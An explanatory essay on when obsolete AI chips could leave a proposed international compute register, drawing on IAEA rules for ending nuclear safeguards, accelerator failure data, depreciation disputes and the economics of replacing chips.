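# Retiring obsolete AI chips from compute accounting and verifying their destruction

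## Why a register of AI chips needs a rule for leaving it

An AI chip register is a proposed list of the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. It would record each chip's owner and location, and inspectors would check the entries against the hardware. The idea comes from researchers who want states to be able to agree on limits to AI development and detect each other's cheating. They borrow a good deal from nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states' accounts of their uranium and plutonium.

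No such register exists as of late 2026, and neither does an agreement to create one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty that includes a register, but they concede that the political will for it is absent. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also place such agreements in the future. The checks they describe serve American export controls and might later help with a treaty.

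Owners replace, sell and scrap chips. A register that could not drop entries would go on listing chips long after they had been shredded, so it needs an exit rule that sets when a chip may leave. After a chip leaves, nobody has to report it or show it to inspectors.

### What an accelerator is

The chips in question are accelerators such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI250 and Google's TPUs, which are built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early plan for monitoring these chips, distinguishes them from the graphics cards in gaming computers because they exchange data with one another much faster. That speed lets thousands of accelerators train one model together.

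An AI "chip" is an assembly of parts. The processor die, a thin rectangle of silicon cut from a larger wafer, does the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it supply it with data. The die and memory share a package, which sits on a circuit board with the parts that supply its power. The boards go into servers, often eight accelerators to a server. These layers can fail separately, so a dead server may hold eight working accelerators, and a faulty board may carry a working die.

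Very few companies make the important parts of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging step, while only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Monitors at a handful of factories could therefore count nearly every accelerator as it is made. There is no similar bottleneck when chips go out of use, because that happens wherever their owners keep them.

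### Why the proposals count chips

AI development needs algorithms, data and computing hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that hardware is the easiest of these to control verifiably, because it is physical. A regime could watch data centres instead of chips, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises against relying on this. Covert data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites. The *Summary* of that report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, adds that many data centres do no AI training.

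Most of the proposed limits apply to the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that training consists of. A training-compute threshold is the total FLOP above which a run needs permission or is forbidden. Regulators would rather limit the capabilities of the finished model, but nobody can predict those reliably before training. MIRI calls the threshold a useful but imperfect proxy for those capabilities.

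The draft treaty requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP and bans runs above 10²⁴. To relate these limits to hardware, it measures chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of a single Nvidia H100, 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Running at their rated speed, sixteen H100s would reach 10²² operations in about 7.3 days.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the same run would take "around one week", which holds only if all sixteen chips work at full rated speed throughout. In a cost estimate, they assume half that speed, at which the run would take a little over two weeks. At full speed, the sixteen chips would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴, while a thousand H100-equivalents would need under twelve days.

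The draft sets a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster must be in a declared facility. Each state must submit a register of its clusters that lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and must update it at least every 90 days. Smaller sets may stay outside declared facilities, provided nobody pools or networks them into a larger cluster. Shavit proposes a broader directory that links each accelerator's unique identifier to its owner, though a small number in private hands might be exempt.

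How many chips a regime can safely lose track of depends heavily on where it sets the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set an upper limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the top of that range, the same thousand H100-equivalents would need about 32 years to reach the limit.

### Two ways an exit rule can go wrong

Chips that leave the register too early, while they still work or someone could make them work, join a pool of computing power that nobody monitors. The pool could matter even if it were small by the industry's standards. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If those were all H100s, a thousand would be about one in 20,000.

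A facility of that size would also be hard to find from outside. They estimate that satellites can identify a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site of 1,000 needs only the kind of cooling equipment found on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source study, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also argue that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the search for hidden chips is needed only once, when the agreement begins. A loose exit rule would undo that, because chips could keep leaving monitored facilities years later with valid paperwork.

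Retired chips may still matter after newer ones far surpass them. Scher and colleagues argue that new production doesn't make the existing stock unimportant, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total. Shavit says that accelerators sold before monitoring began may become less important as hardware improves, but grants that these untracked chips limit how small a training run the system can detect.

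I agree with the second view when the agreement sets a fixed limit on training, as the draft does, because an old chip can do the same computation no matter how many newer chips exist. If the only concern were that someone might overtake the leading developers, a chip's age would matter more.

Chips that are harmless when they leave the register also might not stay harmless. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation a given capability requires, by a factor of about three a year in the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If that continued for two years, about 110 H100-equivalents could do what takes 1,000 today, and by then nobody would know where the removed chips were.

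The opposite error is never to let chips leave. Inspectors would then keep counting scrap, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, supplies a formula that shows how the work grows. Say the register lists N chips and a serious violation involves M of them, which are not where they should be. An inspector who picks one entry at random misses the violation with probability 1 − M/N, and after n independent picks the chance of having missed it every time is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. To catch the violation with probability p, in checks carried out F times a year, inspectors must examine this many chips a year:

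n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

When M is small beside N, the number of chips inspectors must examine is almost exactly proportional to N. With 20 million listed chips, a violation of 1,000 chips, one inspection round a year and a 90% chance of detection, they must examine about 46,000. Leaving another 20 million dead chips on the list raises that to about 92,000, with no gain in security. The extra work is more a nuisance than a catastrophe, since Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year. If a violation took 10,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine only a tenth as many in each case.

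The burden on owners may well be greater. They would have to store dead hardware, keep it identifiable, report on it every quarter and, under the draft treaty, give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving it. This would give owners a motive to dispose of scrap without reporting it, and once some did, the register would become less reliable. If an inspector asked for a chip that was missing, nobody could tell whether it had been carelessly thrown out or diverted.

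Removing working chips from the register too early is harder to correct than keeping scrap on it too long. A regime that keeps scrap listed wastes some storage and inspection, but it can remove the scrap the next year. To recover working chips that left the register last year, it first has to find them.

### Stopping, breaking, selling, destroying

A company that "got rid of" its old chips may have done any of four things, each of which leaves the hardware in a different state.

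A retired chip is one that its owner has taken out of service, whether or not it still works. Retirement does not change the chip, so the owner can plug it back in. A register that dropped chips when they were retired would be relying on the owner's stated intention not to use them again.

Or the chips may have broken. An accelerator is an assembly, so the fault may lie in a power component or a connector while the die still works. A unit labeled broken has failed someone's test, and a repair shop with the right parts can sometimes fix it.

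A sale changes even less, since the chip is as capable as before and the register needs only a new name and address beside the same serial number. The danger is a gap in the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held an item from one check to the next. Shavit proposes that if unfinished chips go missing in the supply chain, the most recent holder bears responsibility, and a regime could apply the same principle to used chips. The regime would still have to deal with sellers who describe working accelerators as scrap and buyers in countries outside the agreement.

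Only destruction removes the computing power permanently, and only if it reaches the parts of the chip that do the computing. Destruction is also hard to prove. Inspectors can use a serial number to match a chip in a warehouse to its register entry, but they cannot do this with a heap of fragments, and more thorough destruction leaves less to check. Shavit notes in a footnote that if many chips belonging to one owner are lost or "destroyed beyond recognition", the verifying body can investigate whether the owner is lying.

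These events can happen in almost any order. A data centre might retire working servers, sell them to a broker, and never learn whether the broker shredded them or shipped them on. An exit rule has to specify which event ends the duty to report and what evidence shows it happened.

### How much the proposals say about disposal

Proposals for verifying AI agreements discuss the production, location and use of chips at length. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten sorted into tables, seven include a registry of chip locations, seven provide for on-site inspectors and six track production. The tables have no row for retirement or destruction. That is partly an effect of the sorting, since one of the eight, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, does have a clause on the subject. Still, the omission suggests that retirement and destruction have received less attention.

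*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises its framework around use. In this framework, verifiers should confirm that declared computing was what its owner claimed, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Such a collection might well consist of retired hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would follow each chip through its whole life, but it mentions destruction only in a single sentence comparing the registry to nuclear material accountancy.

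Two works go further. Baker's appendix on how inspectors might verify chip accounts lists "elimination facilities" among the places where accelerators may lawfully be. The draft treaty has a paragraph on disposal but leaves the technical details to an unwritten annex. Both works take nuclear arms control as their main precedent, and it already has rules for exit. The IAEA has formal conditions under which material stops being subject to safeguards.

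## How nuclear safeguards come to an end

The rules for ending safeguards are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), a model text better known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons base their agreements with the IAEA on it. Each accepts safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful activities, starting after mining and milling. The country then accounts for the material until one of the agreement's conditions for ending safeguards is met.

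### The exits in the model agreement

Under paragraph 11 of the agreement, safeguards on nuclear material end when the IAEA determines that the state has consumed it (for example, by splitting uranium atoms in a reactor), that the state has diluted it until it is useless for any nuclear activity of concern, or that it has become "practicably irrecoverable". Material in this last category still exists, and a chemist could extract it, but only with unreasonable effort.

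A state can also remove material from its books by exporting it. Under paragraph 12, safeguards end in the exporting state once the receiving state has assumed responsibility for the material. The IAEA records each transfer and, if the receiving state also has safeguards, records that they have been re-applied there.

Under paragraph 13, the state and the IAEA must agree on the circumstances in which safeguards may end on material put to non-nuclear uses, such as making alloys or ceramics. Under paragraph 35, they must also agree that the material is practicably irrecoverable. If someone could still recover the uranium from the alloy, the state can only ask for an exemption, which is reversible.

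This list includes non-nuclear use and practicable irrecoverability, though people sometimes shorten it to consumption, dilution and transfer. Practicable irrecoverability, the test the IAEA applies to nuclear waste, is the more serious omission. Most of the argument about when safeguards should end has been about that test, because it depends on a judgement about how much effort it would take to recover the material.

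A state cannot make this judgement alone. If it considers that recovering material from residue is not practicable "for the time being", safeguards continue and the state and the IAEA consult about which measures to apply. The accounts have a category for this, called retained waste. According to the IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary*, retained waste remains under safeguards at the site that stores it but no longer counts in that site's inventory. The operator has to move it back into the inventory before processing it, shipping it elsewhere or asking for safeguards to end.

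Paragraph 14 also lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine. Safeguards stop only while the material is in that use and resume as soon as it returns to peaceful activity. In the meantime the state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material.

### Exemptions for small amounts

The exemptions in paragraphs 36 to 38 release material that is still usable. They are acceptable because the amounts are small or the uses harmless, and because safeguards can be reapplied. If a state requests an exemption within the limits, the agreement obliges the IAEA to grant it.

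Some exemptions depend on the type of material or its use. A state can exempt gram quantities or less of plutonium, enriched uranium or uranium-233 used as a sensor in an instrument. It can also exempt recoverable material in non-nuclear use, and plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238.

Paragraph 37 adds a general allowance, with limits on how much the whole country may have exempted at any one time:

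- one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, on a weighted scale
- ten tonnes in total of natural uranium and of depleted uranium with an enrichment above 0.5%
- twenty tonnes of depleted uranium at 0.5% or below
- twenty tonnes of thorium

Enrichment is the share of uranium that is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In natural uranium it is about 0.7%. On the weighted scale, plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, and uranium below 20% counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. The one-kilogram allowance therefore covers about 1.1 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment, or 80 kg at 5%. The IAEA's Board of Governors can raise any of these limits, but only uniformly.

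The limits are cautious compared with the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. For the least dangerous materials, it is 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium or thorium. These figures allow for processing losses, so they differ from the critical mass of a weapon.

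A state can thus exempt at most an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium. The 80 kg of 5% uranium would contain 4 kg of uranium-235, about a nineteenth of a significant quantity. But a state can exempt a whole significant quantity of natural uranium, which must be enriched or irradiated in a reactor before it is useful for a weapon.

Paragraph 38 requires provision for reapplying safeguards to exempted material if the state wants to process it or store it with safeguarded material. Otherwise a state could use its exemption allowance to make the accounts of a working plant unclear. The records use separate codes for exemption and "de-exemption", so the IAEA can track material as it leaves safeguards and returns to them.

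### What comes off the books and which duties survive

Once the IAEA approves the end of safeguards on a batch of waste, the state reports an inventory change that removes the material from the facility's account. In countries with only the basic safeguards agreement, nobody has to report on the material or verify it again, according to *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, a 2018 paper by Hogue, Moran and colleagues from three US government nuclear sites and Texas A&M University.

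The accounts record the reason for each reduction in the inventory. Uranium that a reactor burns up is recorded as a nuclear loss. A measured discard is waste that the operator has measured, or estimated from measurements, and disposed of so that it is unsuitable for nuclear use. "Other loss" covers accidents and theft, so a fall in the inventory doesn't always mean that safeguards have properly ended. Stolen plutonium, for example, comes off a plant's inventory without meeting any condition in paragraph 11. The state must also send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount.

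Many countries have accepted further duties under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the IAEA's Board approved in 1997. The IAEA wanted a fuller picture of each country's nuclear activities after discovering undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states. A state with a protocol in force must report the location or further processing of intermediate- and high-level waste containing plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, even after safeguards on it have ended. Repackaging doesn't count as processing, nor does conditioning that doesn't separate elements. Inspectors may still ask to visit this waste. The protocol also requires information on the quantities, uses and locations of most exempted material.

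Ending safeguards may be less final than Hogue and colleagues suggest, even without an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) lists four general conditions for ending safeguards on conditioned waste, which is waste that operators have compacted or fixed in a material such as cement or glass. The state must have told the IAEA where it stores the waste. It must also agree to report any later move without delay, to give advance notice of any processing to recover the material, and to put the material back under safeguards before that processing starts. These commitments usually appear in a document specific to the facility. The guidance doesn't limit them to states with an Additional Protocol.

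Routine inventory checks stop when safeguards on nuclear waste end, which creates an opportunity to cheat. The IAEA describes a plant that can extract 99.99% of the nuclear material passing through it. The operator could deliberately run the plant less efficiently to leave more material in the waste, understate the amount, and extract it later. The operator could also report more material in the waste than it contains and divert the difference. The accounts would appear to balance in both cases. Inspectors therefore need confidence in the measurements before they end safeguards on the waste.

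### Turning "practicably irrecoverable" into a number

An inspector can measure how much uranium a drum of contaminated cement contains, but the phrase "practicably irrecoverable" gives no figure to compare with the measurement. The IAEA adopted a policy to address this in mid-1994. Its safeguards department explained in *Termination of international safeguards on nuclear material discards* that waste had to meet specific criteria for its type, form of conditioning and concentration of nuclear material. The policy focused on conditioned waste from reprocessing, the chemical separation of uranium and plutonium from spent fuel. It also asked the state storing the waste to tell the IAEA if the waste was later moved or processed.

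The policy was internal. Hogue and colleagues, one of whom took part in the expert meetings that preceded it, report that the experts directly recommended maximum concentrations for unconditioned waste. For conditioned waste, the experts used a calculation with cost as a proxy for the effort of recovery.

In 2016 the IAEA asked another group of experts how to revise the criteria and extend them to more kinds of waste. They mainly advised that recovering material from waste should be less attractive than getting it some other way. For enriched uranium and plutonium, they wanted recovery to take ten times the effort of producing similar material from ore. For natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, they thought equal effort was enough. They also wanted the limits to reflect how much of each material a weapon requires and whether workers would need heavy shielding to extract it.

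Ore is a sensible benchmark because a state that wants to obtain uranium secretly could try to mine it. Waste that is no easier to exploit than ore doesn't give that state an easier way to get uranium. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, already had limits based on ore containing 1,000 grams of uranium per tonne. But these limits did not depend on the form of the waste, so a given amount of uranium counted the same in loose rags as in solid ceramic.

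Hogue and colleagues combined the experts' advice with Euratom's starting point in a formula:

T = c · W · Σ (kₚ · Eₚ · Hₚ · Vₚ)

The sum runs over five steps that turn waste into purified uranium or plutonium oxide: unpacking and preparing it, crushing it, dissolving it, separating the nuclear material chemically, and converting the result to oxide. The symbols have these meanings:

- T is the highest concentration at which safeguards may end, in grams of nuclear material per tonne of waste.
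- W is the weight of material that makes up one significant quantity, in kilograms. For enriched uranium it is the weight of all the uranium, including the other isotopes.
- kₚ is the share of the total effort that each step takes with ore. The proposed values are 0.05, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.20, so crushing counts most.
- Eₚ is the effort a step takes with this kind of waste, where the same step with ore is 100.
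- Hₚ increases the effort for dangerously radioactive waste. It is 1 below a dose rate of 1 gray an hour at one metre, 5 from there up to 10 grays an hour, and 20 from 10 upwards. At more than 10 grays an hour, about 70% of unshielded workers would be totally incapacitated within a four-hour shift.
- Vₚ adjusts for volume. Burning a tonne of contaminated clothing leaves less than 100 kg of ash to crush and dissolve, so Vₚ is 0.1 or less for those steps.
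- c is a constant that converts effort into a concentration.

To find c, Hogue and colleagues apply the formula to natural uranium in ore and set T to 1,000. Each Eₚ is 100, the shares add up to 1, and Hₚ and Vₚ are 1, so the sum is 100. One significant quantity of natural uranium is 10,000 kg, which means c must be 0.001.

Now take waste encapsulated in cement that is not very radioactive. Workers have to cut the container open and peel it off, which doubles the effort of the first step to 200. The other steps are no harder than with ore. The weighted effort is

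0.05 × 200 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.15 × 100 + 0.20 × 100 = 105

For natural uranium, the limit is 0.001 × 10,000 × 105, or 1,050 grams per tonne. For uranium enriched to 5%, the significant quantity of 75 kg of uranium-235 is contained in 1,500 kg of uranium, so the limit is about 160 grams per tonne. At 90% enrichment, the significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kg of uranium, and the limit is 3 grams per tonne.

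Hogue and colleagues calculated limits for other kinds of waste in the same way:

| Form | Natural uranium (g/t) | 5% enriched (g/t) | 90% enriched (g/t) | Amount holding one significant quantity at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | 1,000 | – | – | 10,000 t |
| Cement | 1,050 | 160 | 3 | 9,500 t |
| Unconditioned combustible waste | 350 | 50 | 1 | 29,000 t |
| High-level waste in ceramic | – | 4,160 | 80 | 360 t |

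The formula is easiest to understand from the last column. Cement is 5% harder to process than ore, so its limit is set so that a state would have to process about 5% less of it to obtain a significant quantity, which keeps the total effort the same. Combustible waste is easy to process, so its uranium must be much more dilute. The limit for ceramic is high mainly because the waste is so radioactive that workers would need a hot cell, a heavily shielded room with remote handling.

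Equal effort does not produce equally dangerous material, though. Ten thousand tonnes of ore hold ten tonnes of natural uranium, which still needs enrichment or irradiation. The 9,500 tonnes of cement at the 90% limit hold enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. The tenfold margin would partly correct this, but Hogue and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't yet include it. Including it would lower the cement limits for uranium enriched to 5% and 90% to about 16 and 0.3 grams per tonne.

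The values of Eₚ are also rough estimates by experts at the four institutions, and Hogue and colleagues call them "somewhat subjective". The estimates leave out the work of acquiring and installing the equipment, as well as differences in processing time. Hogue and colleagues present all the values as provisional and suggest that the IAEA replace them with better ones from its own experience.

There is no public sign that the IAEA has adopted the formula. Its 2025 guidance keeps the underlying comparison, treating material as practicably irrecoverable when producing similar material from scratch would be more economical. The guidance sorts waste into six categories by how hard it is to take apart, from unconditioned waste to ceramic, and allows higher concentrations if recovery would need a hot cell. But it describes the actual values as "usually negotiable on a case-by-case basis". A later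 call for a *Technical Meeting on the Development of Strategies for Terminating Safeguards* covered sharing experience and preparing training materials but announced no new limits.

For unconditioned waste, the IAEA also limits the total amount of material that can leave safeguards. The cap is a percentage of a facility's inventory or throughput, a percentage of a significant quantity across the country, or both. A concentration limit alone would let a state release any amount of material if it was dilute enough.

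One of the guidance's case studies, which the IAEA composed from real experiences, illustrates the negotiation. A reactor operator wanted to send about 200 tonnes of turbine parts abroad for recycling. Calculations suggested that the parts might contain up to 40 milligrams of low-enriched uranium in total, far too little to verify. The two facilities didn't know how to report it, so they consulted the IAEA and the regional safeguards authority, and together they settled on declaring the parts as unconditioned waste. Such confusion was one reason for writing the guidance. When the IAEA announced the draft, it said that states often found the rules for waste hard to interpret, and that many people wrongly believed low-level waste didn't interest inspectors.

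### Closed-down and decommissioned facilities

Inspectors also need to know when they can stop watching a plant. The IAEA counted more than 200 nuclear facilities that had permanently shut down by March 2023. A state still has safeguards obligations for a plant after shutting it down and removing its nuclear material.

The Additional Protocol distinguishes two later stages. A closed-down facility has stopped operating and no longer holds nuclear material, but it still has the equipment to restart. A decommissioned facility has also had that equipment removed or disabled. *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle* explains that obligations under a comprehensive safeguards agreement last until the IAEA has determined that the facility is decommissioned. If a state is required to notify the IAEA of a closed-down facility and fails to do so, that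 facility is undeclared, just as a hidden working one would be.

The IAEA distinguishes the two stages using an essential equipment list, which it compiles for each facility when it examines the design. The list covers the equipment, systems and structures the plant needs to operate, and may include instructions for checking whether each item is usable. The IAEA considers a plant capable of its intended function from the day essential equipment arrives until inspectors have verified that the operator has removed it or made it inoperable.

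The equipment matters because an empty plant that still has it can resume work as soon as someone delivers material. A plant without its essential equipment would need rebuilding first, which takes longer and gives inspectors more to notice. The rule therefore depends on what the plant could still do, whatever its owner intends, and the same test could be used for retired accelerators in a chip register. Disabling the essential equipment is enough if inspectors verify it, and nobody has to demolish the building.

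Safeguards work decreases before that point. *Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities* notes that meeting the safeguards objectives takes less effort as nuclear material and essential equipment leave the site.

Nuclear material may still be found at a plant after it has been decommissioned. In another of the IAEA's case studies, a former enrichment plant had already passed the test for decommissioning when the clean-up produced a large volume of soil contaminated with 4% enriched uranium. The state and the IAEA agreed to return the more contaminated soil to the nuclear material accounts as an "accidental gain", and then to end safeguards on it under the rules for waste.

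## How AI chips age and when owners stop using them

Most AI chips still work when their owners switch them off for good. A chip may break, fall behind newer chips, or reach the end of its depreciation schedule. These events often happen years apart, and only a breakdown reduces the chip's computing power.

### How often accelerators fail

Some of the best public evidence on breakdowns comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the error logs of Delta's 448 A100s over 895 days and its 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s logged 14,821 serious errors, about one every 1.4 hours across all of them. But over these periods staff replaced only four A100s, which would no longer start up, and two H100s, which had memory faults.

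Most errors go away when staff reset the chip or restart the server, so replacements are much rarer than errors. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, converts the replacements into yearly rates of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. These rates are based on only six replacements, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and 0.1% to 3% for the H100s.

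People also quote a much higher failure rate of 9% a year, which Zeoli points out is based on interruptions to a training job, and a chip that interrupts a job usually goes back into use after a restart. The figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. 3DTested reports that the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, 148 times because of faulty GPUs and 72 times because of their memory. Those 220 stoppages work out at about nine a year for every hundred chips.

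Engineers expect equipment to fail often when new, rarely in mid-life and often again when it wears out, a pattern they call the bathtub curve. Delta had a serious error every nine minutes during testing. Once it opened to users, the rate fell tenfold and then showed no clear trend, so the A100s had not begun to wear out after two and a half years. But liquid cooling kept them at about 40°C on average, and they were busy only about half the time, so chips that train models around the clock may not last as well.

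Some evidence comes from an older, more heavily used fleet. According to Zeoli, Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran about 27,700 V100s, the model before the A100, at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. That figure excludes all other kinds of failure.

Newer chips may wear out because of their memory. On the Delta supercomputer, H100s averaged one uncorrectable memory error per chip every 88,768 hours, or about ten years, while A100s averaged one about every 32 years. The H100s have 2.4 times as much memory as the A100s but the same number of spare rows (512) to replace faulty ones. Memory faults do not necessarily affect the processor die.

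### Depreciation periods and the dispute over them

Companies spread the cost of a server over its estimated useful life, a practice called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses if depreciated over four years and $5,000 a year over eight. Managers choose the period, and a longer one raises reported profits in the early years.

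In the first half of the 2020s, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all lengthened the period over which they depreciate their servers from three or four years to six (theCUBE Research). In January 2025, Amazon cut the period for some of its servers and networking equipment to five years, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI (*Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, 2026). In the same month, Meta extended the period for most of its servers to 5.5 years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion (Feeley, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, 2026). Microsoft and Alphabet were still using six years in June 2026 (李, *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*).

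Amazon also decided in late 2024 to retire some equipment early. The resulting charges were about $920 million for that quarter, according to a filing quoted in the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. They covered servers and networking equipment in general, so they don't show that Amazon retired any accelerators.

The investor Michael Burry thinks all these periods are too long and puts the hardware's real life at two to three years. If he is right, the big cloud companies would overstate their earnings by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to the National Law Review. Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because they have found that the chips last that long.

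Another critic, Brightman, considers an asset obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of its purchase price (Fortune, 2026). Zeoli accepts a six-year life but objects to depreciating the chips by the same amount every year. He estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 would earn half of its six-year net income in the first two years.

Much of this dispute is irrelevant to a register. Brightman's test includes the purchase price, which the owner has already paid when it decides whether to switch a chip off, so a chip can be a poor investment and still be worth running. Rajgopal makes the converse point that old chips in working order don't prove the accounts are right.

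Write-off would be a bad trigger for removing chips from a register. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after fully depreciating them. An owner could also have its chips removed earlier by revising an accounting estimate.

### How old working accelerators are

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, has said that it has never retired an A100 server, although the A100 came out in 2020. Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, has said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are fully loaded. ServerNews' *AWS* reports both statements but warns that the two men may have been trying to reassure investors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who also has an interest in reassuring investors, claimed in October 2026 that GPUs now last eight years or more, according to ixbt.com's *Nvidia* (2026).

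A contract is better evidence, because a customer has committed money. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, has agreed to supply A100s into 2029, when the model will be nine years old, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

Cloud companies eventually withdraw old chip models. Zeoli notes that Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the model's launch, and that Microsoft withdrew the V100 after eight. He says that chip failure was not the reason in either case. These ages are counted from each model's launch, so chips bought later were in service for less time. Losing software support can also lead owners to replace their chips. In August 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips.

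### When an owner replaces a working chip

Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 performs about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as an H100 and nearly three times as many as an A100. The gain per dollar can be much smaller. At the rental prices in the table below, a B200 performs only about 10% more operations per dollar than an H100.

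| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | 312 | 990 | 2,250 |
| Rated power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Operations a second per watt (trillions) | 0.78 | 1.41 | 2.25 |
| Rent per chip-hour, September 2026 | $1.02–1.58 | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| Chips that one megawatt supports | 1,250 | 714 | 500 |
| Hourly rent from one megawatt | $1,275–1,975 | $2,340 | $3,375 |

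The A100 rents come from Zeoli. The other rents come from the trading platform Ornn, as reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* on the Korean news site iNews24. The number of chips per megawatt follows from a rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* that a data centre, including cooling and other equipment, draws about twice the rated power of its chips.

Suppose an owner has filled its site with H100s and cannot get more power. It can install B200s only by removing H100s, so it has to compare what each model would earn from the same megawatt. Replacement pays when

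R_new / P_new − R_old / P_old > K_new / P_new − S_old / P_old

R is a chip's yearly rental income, and P is the power the site needs to run it. K is the yearly cost of buying and installing a new chip, including interest, and S is the resale value of an old one, spread over the same years. Electricity and space cost about the same per megawatt whichever chips are installed, so the formula leaves them out. An owner short of floor space can use the same formula with square metres in place of megawatts.

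At September rents, switching to B200s brings in about $1,030 more an hour from each megawatt. If customers rent the chips 70% of the time, as Zeoli assumes, that comes to about $6.3 million a year, or $12,700 for each of the 500 new chips. Over five years, the owner would gain about $63,000 per B200, before interest. The owner should therefore replace the H100s if the cost of buying and installing a B200, minus the proceeds from selling the 1.4 H100s it displaces, is less than that. Zeoli puts the full cost of an H100 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, at $40,000. A B200 costs more, so the decision could be close.

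An owner with spare power can add new chips without removing old ones. It should keep an old chip running as long as the rent exceeds the running cost, which Zeoli puts at about $0.40 an hour for an A100. Even if an H100 cost twice as much to run, it would earn about $2.50 an hour above its running cost, or $15,000 a year at 70% use. An H100 that the owner of a crowded site removes as obsolete is therefore worth buying for an owner with spare power, so its removal is weak evidence that it is no longer useful.

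The owner of a data centre will probably have to decide several times when to retire its chips. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports that in October 2026 Microsoft lengthened the expected life of its buildings from 15 years to 25. A building that lasts 25 years would hold about four successive sets of six-year servers.

### How the shortage of 2026 kept old chips in use

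Rents for old chips normally fall. Zeoli reports that an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and that one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. By March 2026, the price of those contracts had risen to $2.35. On Ornn's index, the hourly rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month before 7 September.

A rise like that makes replacement less attractive. With the H100 at $2.69 and the B200 at the same $6.75, switching would have earned the owner about $17,800 a year per new chip instead of $12,700.

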